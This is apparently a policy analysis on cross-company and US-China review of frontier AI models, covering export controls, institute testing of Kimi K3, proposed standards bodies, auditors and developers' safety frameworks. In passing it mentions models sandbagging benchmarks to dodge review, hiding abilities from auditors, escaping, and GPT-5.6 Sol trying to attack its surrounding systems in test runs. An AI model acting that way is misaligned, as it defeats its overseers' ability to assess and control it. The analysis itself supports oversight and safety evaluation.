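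Other disputes make cooperation politically harder. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to develop K3. Neither company had publicly addressed the claim by late July, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). The commentary warns that a ban on Chinese models would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

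### What may companies tell one another?

American export controls could interrupt a review without notice. If a Chinese company had been testing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, the order against Anthropic would have ended its access the same day.

The controls also cover some technical knowledge, whether a company emails it abroad or explains it on a call. They generally exempt published information. Since 2022, the special controls on hacking technology have also exempted vulnerability reports sent to people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating a fix. OpenAI could probably tell Moonshot about a flaw in Moonshot's own software under that exemption. Explaining to several competitors how an unreleased model could attack power stations would be much riskier legally, because those competitors aren't responsible for fixing the power stations' flaws. Some companies face further limits.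 The Commerce Department put Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it any technology the rules cover.

Chinese law creates a more direct problem for a safety call. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. MiniMax could therefore tell the maintainers of open-source software about the flaws M4 found in it, but probably could not tell OpenAI or Google. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under these rules, and Chinese participants would want an official answer before the first call.

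China also requires companies to get approval before sending "important data" abroad, a broad category that officials define by sector. This rule should rarely affect test transcripts based on invented tasks, but it might affect records of real customers' conversations. Developers must also register a chatbot or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment concentrates on banned political content, discrimination and privacy, so it can't replace tests of whether a model can help with a weapon. These requirements should not prevent American companies from opening a private API to a few Chinese testers, because the rules exempt services that the public can't use.

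Some of the obstacles are the companies' own policies. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. The two companies could exempt named testers more quickly than either government could change a law.

### Warning two rival governments

Under Musk's plan, competitors would appeal to government if a developer ignored their warning. Suppose Moonshot's testers find that an unreleased American model can take control of a common type of factory equipment, and the developer dismisses the finding. If Moonshot then warned Beijing, Chinese officials would have no power to stop the release, but China's intelligence services would learn that the equipment is vulnerable, perhaps before its owners did. An American company that warned Washington about a Chinese model would create the same danger in reverse.

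Neither side could easily promise to keep such a warning from its spies. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the NSA helps run the government's testing process and also breaks into foreign computers.

Companies could reduce the risk by sharing warnings more widely than the details of an attack. Both governments would receive the same short notice at the same time, naming the model, the general type of danger and the planned release date. Only the developer and the maker of the vulnerable product would receive the working attack. Once the maker had fixed the flaw, the reviewers could explain it to everyone.

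One precedent is the international convention on nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. China and the United States have both joined it. A country must tell others when and where an accident happened and how radiation might spread, but it does not have to hand over its reactor designs. The comparison is imperfect because attackers can use even a vague warning about software to work out where to start looking, whereas people can do little with news of a radioactive cloud except take shelter.

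### Which channels already exist?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran them without involving institutions that had technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over those models.

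Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but by July Washington had issued no statement. Asia Society points to a weakness in both governments, where the people who can test models have little power and the officials with power lack that ability. Treasury Secretary Bessent, for example, leads the wider trade negotiations but has only a small staff and little experience of AI.

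China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese universities and research institutions launched in February 2025. It is a network of experts with no clear authority over what developers release. CnAISDA and CAISI could agree in technical discussions on how to test a model, but more senior officials in each government would have to act on the result.

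Sam Altman suggested before Trump and Xi's planned meeting in late September that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Ruberry. But in December, Ma still described the official US-China arrangement as a dialogue on risks and benefits, and cited no agreement to test models or report incidents. Asia Society expected the process to take at least one or two years. It thought biological, nuclear and radiological dangers might be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither country wants such weapons to spread, while each suspects the other of cyberattacks.

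Unofficial contacts can move faster. In October, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff on Chinese safety work. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted, according to the Politico report that Maxwell summarises. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia AI can't answer for the Chinese government or promise that DeepSeek will join a call, but it has tested a DeepSeek model and knows people at the American companies. It could help find the right contacts and translate the first rules for sharing warnings.

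### Testing without permission

CAISI can test any Chinese model it can download or reach online without an agreement with the developer. It has published evaluations of DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that the Kimi model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's, especially at hacking and mathematics.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model launched online and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI published it despite the pause on its reports.

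The testers first tested K3 on exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It scored 32% for its progress towards working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

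K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. Moonshot had four days to respond to the findings but was not required to, and it published the weights.

Testing without the developer's help has limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. They also couldn't test how further training might change the model. Three months later, Moonshot had raised the same base model's score on its own hacking test from 33.3% to 81%. Few attackers could afford training on that scale, but a hostile government could. A proper review of an open-weight model should therefore include some retraining before release, which only the developer can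 make possible.

Testers who are not invited may also assess a model late. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights had been released. UK AISI published its comparison of the model with Mythos 5 about five weeks later. The institute might have tested the model earlier if Moonshot had invited it, although its staff had to rebuild their test environment that autumn.

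Concordia AI included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparison with DeepSeek's model. So testers in each country are already examining the other country's public models, without any agreement to send the developers their findings first.

### Who would benefit?

Chinese critics suspect that American safety proposals are designed to protect American companies. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, made this case in September after Amodei called for slower development. It quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that the leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Another researcher argued that established companies could afford audits and tests more easily than newcomers. The newspaper noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion.

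These critics draw partly on Amodei's own words. In the same essay, he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and supported continued controls on advanced chips. A Chinese executive could reasonably ask why a company that wants to stop China from catching up should be trusted to review Chinese models. China's Foreign Ministry responded to his argument by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

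These objections apply less strongly to Musk's plan than to a slowdown. Musk would give Chinese and American companies the same right to test each other's models. His July version, which covered only models far more intelligent than any existing one, would also have mainly affected the leading American developers. But a Chinese company might still fear that several American reviewers would outvote it.

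American critics can answer that Chinese developers have done little to earn access. Most have published few safety results, and DeepSeek announced its policy only in December. The critics also worry that a Chinese company could not refuse a government demand for what it had learned. That concern would remain even if every Chinese tester were honest, so any arrangement should limit what testers can take away instead of depending on their promises.

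### From incident alerts to unreleased models

The steps below run from the easiest to the hardest. Each would be useful even if the companies never reached the next one.

| Step | What the companies would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Tell one another when a model has escaped or attacked someone | China's rules on unpublished flaws |
| Shared test methods | Agree on how to build secure tests and grade the answers | Some biology and hacking questions are dangerous in themselves |
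| Reports on public models | Send a developer the faults they find before publishing them | Limits on access to American models from China |
| Review before weights | Leave a fixed period for testing between the online launch and the download | Commercial pressure to publish quickly |
| Supervised testing | Let foreign testers use an unreleased model at a neutral site | Consent from both governments |
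| Direct exchange | Give competitors API access to unreleased models | Distillation, export controls and fear of espionage |

An alert can be very short. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American company's systems, the victim would need to know whose agent it was and how to stop it, but not how it was trained. The companies could start by exchanging phone numbers for staff on duty and agreeing on an alert form in English and Chinese.

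Reviewing models before their weights are published would bring the most benefit and require the least secrecy. Moonshot's plans for K3 and K3.1 Pro already included gaps of eleven and twelve days before publication of the weights, about as long as Musk wants for rival review. If Chinese developers promised at least two weeks and agreed to answer serious findings before publishing, foreign testers could do most of their testing through an ordinary API, and no American model would have to leave the country. American developers that publish weights, such as Meta, should accept the same rule, or Chinese companies would have good reason to call it one-sided.

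Supervised testing would need official support. Testers from both countries could work at a site in Singapore, for example, with the model running on its developer's servers and the transcripts kept in the room. Nuclear operators from rival states inspect one another's plants through WANO, so political rivalry does not rule out such visits. But an export order like the one in June would also apply to a Chinese tester in Singapore, so the Commerce Department would have to approve the arrangement.

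US and Chinese developers are very unlikely to exchange unreleased closed models directly while Washington is accusing the proposed Chinese reviewers of industrial-scale copying. If companies want to try it, they should start with a model whose developer is about to publish the weights. That developer has already decided to let competitors study the finished model, so it would give up only a couple of weeks' secrecy by sharing the model early.

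## Would an industry standards body do the job better?

A permanent standards body would probably judge models more fairly than competitors could, because its staff would have no product to sell. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one by September 2026, but there was no sign by early December that it had opened. Their version has no government supervisor, and nobody has explained what it could do to a company that ignored it.

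### Hassabis's proposal

Musk was answering a plan that Demis Hassabis had published on 14 July 2026, six days before Musk's interview. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested that the United States create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers' fees pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

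Hassabis's body would begin with much weaker powers and gain stronger ones later:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. A model that reaches the threshold counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious dangers, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with questions of national security.
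4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical flaw that turns up.

Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from open-source AI. Hassabis wants enough funding to hire first-rate specialists and run large-scale tests.

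Thirty days would be a modest but useful improvement on Musk's week or two. The long agent tasks costed earlier last eight hours each and run 20 at a time, so a tester could run 840 of them in two weeks, enough for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that appears once in 280 tasks. In thirty days the tester could run 1,800, enough for the same chance of seeing behaviour that appears once in 600. A thirty-day review would still miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks about five times out of six.

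The bigger gain comes from having the same people test every model. Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Later it would write private tests that developers couldn't train on. Musk's reviewers would have to write and update tests while also working on their own models. Either group would need a neutral host to keep its questions private.

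The plan could also cover foreign and open-weight models. A law requiring Kimi K3 to pass a test could stop American cloud companies from selling access to it, but people could still download the weights from a server abroad.

Support came quickly. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed the idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

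### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans within about five weeks. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify that companies met them. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

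Amodei made the most far-reaching proposal in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners and proposed regulating them as the FAA regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

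Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals are closer than their labels suggest. Amodei would accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis's tests would eventually become compulsory. The proposals differ mainly in timing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's agency as able to stop a release from the day the agency opened, whereas Hassabis would wait until the tests had earned some trust.

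Amodei's rule would also identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, while Hassabis's would use benchmarks. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, so under Amodei's rule they could plan for a review months ahead. But the rule would miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch that model, but only after it had been trained, and a model that deliberately did badly on them might avoid review.

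OpenAI's position is harder to place between the two. Altman's plan also supported outside testing and a single standards body. After GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, and a standards body with published tests would come closer to that than a phone call from the White House. The campaign group ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, so rejecting these plans would not have freed developers from review.

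One weakness of Amodei's model is that a government AI agency could end up depending on developers to understand their systems, as the FAA did with Boeing. The FAA lets some of Boeing's employees do certification work on its behalf. It had legal power over Boeing, but it relied heavily on the company's engineers to understand the 737 MAX, which it approved before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

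### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

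Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a partnership with the government. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, by 李, is a detailed Chinese account of The Information's reporting on these events.

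SAFA's planned work has four parts:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model is deployed
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out what the developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice
- setting qualifications for outside auditors.

The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Their doubt is reasonable because CAISI's budget is small. Some members wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, though nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. If SAFA does no testing, it will write rules for tests that others run, and will be much less of a replacement for rival review.

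The table compares the planned body with the two proposals that have the clearest terms.

| Question | Hassabis, July | Amodei, June | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | Third parties, and perhaps SAFA |
| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Left open | Presumably its members |
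| Is testing compulsory? | Not at first; later, for the American market | Yes, above a threshold of computing power | No |
| Who can block a release? | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would keep a model off the market | The government | Nobody, on the plans reported so far |

The working group had listed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about the top job. But the group had not contacted everyone on its list, and some candidates may no longer have been under consideration.

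The candidates for scientific adviser show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that tests their models. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He probably understands the dangers as well as anyone, but he could hardly take part in a ruling on an OpenAI model while on that board.

The membership rules were also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation, and people familiar with the plan did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round. The reports do not name SpaceXAI or any Chinese company as a founder. Musk's proposed call would therefore include more of the frontier developers than SAFA would, at least at first.

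The founders modeled SAFA on FINRA, but they have left out the two things that give FINRA its force, compulsory membership and SEC oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA could expel a member that released a model against its advice, but the former member could keep selling the model.

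Dropping the government also exposes SAFA more to competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising them. SAFA would have no such supervisor. It could publish tests with little legal risk, but coordinating a slowdown, as Hassabis imagined his standards body might, would be riskier because SAFA would be organising a joint delay among competitors.

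### What changed on 12 September

Most of the summer's plans were about checking finished models before release. Amodei's September essay turned the debate to how fast companies should build models. He warned that AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months.

Earlier in the year, more than 1,200 people at frontier companies had signed a statement on slowing development, some of them with published reservations. This time, the people in charge agreed too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timing. Amodei published his call at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed it an hour later but soon qualified his endorsement. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working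 through".

One of those details was Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This would fill a gap in Musk's and Hassabis's plans, because a review just before release comes too late to cover a model's use inside the company. A standards body could test a model during the wait, before the model had access to the code and computers used to build its successor.

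Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. The British estimate for hacking put the best open models four to seven months behind. If an American developer produced two generations of models a year and paused for 60 to 90 days for each, it would pause for four to six months a year. That would use up most or all of the lead if every day of pause were a day of lost progress. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model, but it would grow as new models did more of the research.

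The essay also made cooperation look more suspicious to its opponents. A safety call or a standards body could seem routine before 12 September, but afterwards critics could present either one as the place where four competitors would agree to build less. Within a week, customers had sued on roughly that theory.

### The promise to self-police

The White House accord of 29 September covers auditing but not the pace of development. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord's four points deal with internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

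Under the accord's four points, each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. None of the points has one company examine another's models, although Trump's description of the accord sounds like Musk's plan: "They're really going to be policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord had no dates until December, when the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These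 steps remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

SAFA is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, but the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and SAFA may not exist by then. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from a strict answer, but the question is fair because an accountant who has spent years checking passwords and access logs may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

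In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the approach, telling NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

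### Is it regulatory capture?

The night Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

The charge that standards favour large companies has a sound economic basis, because testing has a fixed cost. The $1.8 million search for a rare fault is negligible for Anthropic, but would take 9% of the money of a start-up that had raised $20 million. The established companies would also help to write the tests, and could favour methods they had already paid to develop.

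Sacks's test of their sincerity is weaker. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the ones that don't, so it can honestly want a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first. Sincere and cynical companies would both fail his test. A better test would look at what companies do when safety requires them to give something up and no competitor is involved, such as whether they publish their test failures or give an outside body real power over their own releases. Amodei's June plan does fairly well by that test, because he asked for a government veto that would apply to Anthropic. SAFA does worse because, as proposed so far, it would give nobody a veto.

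Hassabis tried to address the objection about small companies by exempting every model below the frontier. This would protect most start-ups and university researchers, but not a small company that builds on a large open-weight model. The maker of Cursor, for example, might count as a frontier developer under Hassabis's definition if its version of Kimi scored above the threshold, even though it didn't train the original model. Under a sensible rule, whoever first publishes the weights would do most of the testing, and a company that builds on them would test only what it had changed.

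SAFA's founders seem to be heading towards the opposite problem. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier that open-source developers had no part in designing. But leaving those developers out of the first evaluations would leave out the models that most need a check before release. Open-source developers should have seats on the board from the beginning, as Hassabis proposed, and the body should pay for a first round of tests on any open-weight model that reaches the frontier. Paying for the tests would remove most of the objection about cost, but testing would still cause a delay.

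### Who pays the judge?

Employees of a standards body gain nothing when a model is late, so they have little reason to raise a false alarm. But they may have a reason to stay quiet, because the body's members fund it. If three founders paid equal shares, a ruling that drove one out would cost the body a third of its income, compared with an eighth if it had eight equal members. A wider membership would therefore make SAFA more independent as well as more useful.

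How money reaches the tester matters more than where it comes from. Economists led by Esther Duflo showed this in a two-year experiment with industrial polluters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other engineers to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories in this group also cut their pollution.

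Gujarat's remedy would transfer well to AI, although smoke is easier to measure than a model's honesty. Each developer could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund. SAFA would choose the auditor, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Under the December deadlines, each company is instead asked to hire its own auditor, as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment.

A government supervisor would help too, but it would not guarantee effective oversight. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, and the SEC received repeated warnings about him, yet his fraud ended only when he confessed in December 2008. FINRA later said it had no authority over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place. SAFA could miss problems in a similar way if it reviewed only the models a company planned to sell and not the ones it used internally.

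### First step or substitute?

Musk's best argument against a standards body is that it takes too long to set up. Safety calls need only a list of phone numbers and a lawyer, whereas Hassabis wanted his body to be working by the end of 2026, and SAFA's founders were already allowing for 2027. Since Hassabis published his plan, Moonshot has released K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

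A law would take longer still. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. If the act had become law in December 2026, those delayed measures would have started in June 2028.

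Calls could be useful during that time. A year of incident reports would show a new standards body which tests it needed most, and the people on the calls would know whom to ask for help. The White House had also told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle their differences first, and they would need to talk to do that.

The danger is that politicians will treat a call as the solution. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up a new organisation, whether or not it solves anything. Companies have already made many promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed ten more principles in December, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

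So far the companies' promises have not stopped Congress from trying to legislate. Two of the three bills appeared about two months after the White House accord, and Hashim and colleagues consider those two the strongest yet. This is weak evidence, because none of the bills has passed and the president opposes legislation, but lawmakers have evidently not concluded that the companies are handling the problem adequately.

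Developers could reduce the risk of delay by starting the calls now and limiting their purpose. The calls would handle incidents and urgent warnings, which no standards body could deal with fast enough. The new body would take over decisions about whether a model is safe to release as soon as it had staff, with a published date for the handover. If the body still had no testers by that date, Congress would have a verifiable reason to stop waiting for the industry.

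## How do these arrangements compare with existing safety frameworks?

Most large developers have promised to look for dangerous abilities in their models, and European and Californian law now requires them to explain how they do it and to report serious incidents. These frameworks leave almost every launch decision to the developer. None requires developers to show competitors unreleased models or warn them about a danger. Safety calls and early access would inform outsiders sooner, but would not give anyone new power to stop a release.

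### The developers' own policies

In a safety framework, a developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to testing for them and adding safeguards when it finds one. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before launch. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and must halt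 further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of managers, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. OpenAI's policy calls for outside testers only when the company thinks a launch warrants them and they are "available and feasible", so OpenAI can comply without using any.

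The top threshold first became relevant in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards good enough to release the model. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

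The framework evidently slowed OpenAI down and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But smaller-scale training continued throughout, which seems inconsistent with an instruction to halt further development. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new training practices as work in progress, so the company was improvising when written rules would have been most useful.

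Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping experts develop new ones, being in a position to sabotage important work, and automating research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June because of their hacking ability. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document that it wrote to comply with California law.

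According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk, the board and an outside trust must also approve the report.

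Anthropic promises an outside review of a risk report only in limited circumstances, such as when it has removed important details from the public version and the report covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewers read the full report and normally comment within 30 days, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model. They must have no conflict of interest and no financial stake in Anthropic. Amazon and Google own shares in the company, and other competitors would have an obvious conflict of interest. These rules would therefore exclude most of the companies Musk has in mind.

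Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Since 2025 Google has required an internal body to approve the safety case for a model that reaches one of these levels before the model becomes generally available. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the April 2026 version an improvement, but calls its governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement. Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. It came closer than the other developers to promising a warning when it said it would aim to inform the authorities if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to the public (Google DeepMind, 2025).

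xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which still carries SpaceXAI's old name, sorts what it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses, such as hacking. The August 2025 version had set numerical limits, which is unusual. Models could pass only if they answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests and lied in fewer than half of the cases in a standard honesty test. Outsiders can check numerical limits easily, but this honesty limit would have allowed a model that lied in 49% of cases.

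*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the companies could improve considerably by learning from one another. Few companies specified when they would stop developing a model.

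### What if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google was vaguer in its 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

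Anthropic has made promises that work in the opposite direction. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard but won't necessarily delay.

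All of these clauses depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack that information. Safety calls and rival review could provide it. A developer that had tested its competitors' safeguards, or heard a detailed account of them, could hardly claim not to know whether they were strong enough to trigger its promise.

The same information could also do harm. If OpenAI reviewed a competitor's model and found its safeguards weak, and the competitor launched it unchanged, OpenAI would have the confirmation it needs to relax its own safeguards. Each company that joins a review scheme should therefore promise not to use its findings this way.

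### The Seoul commitments

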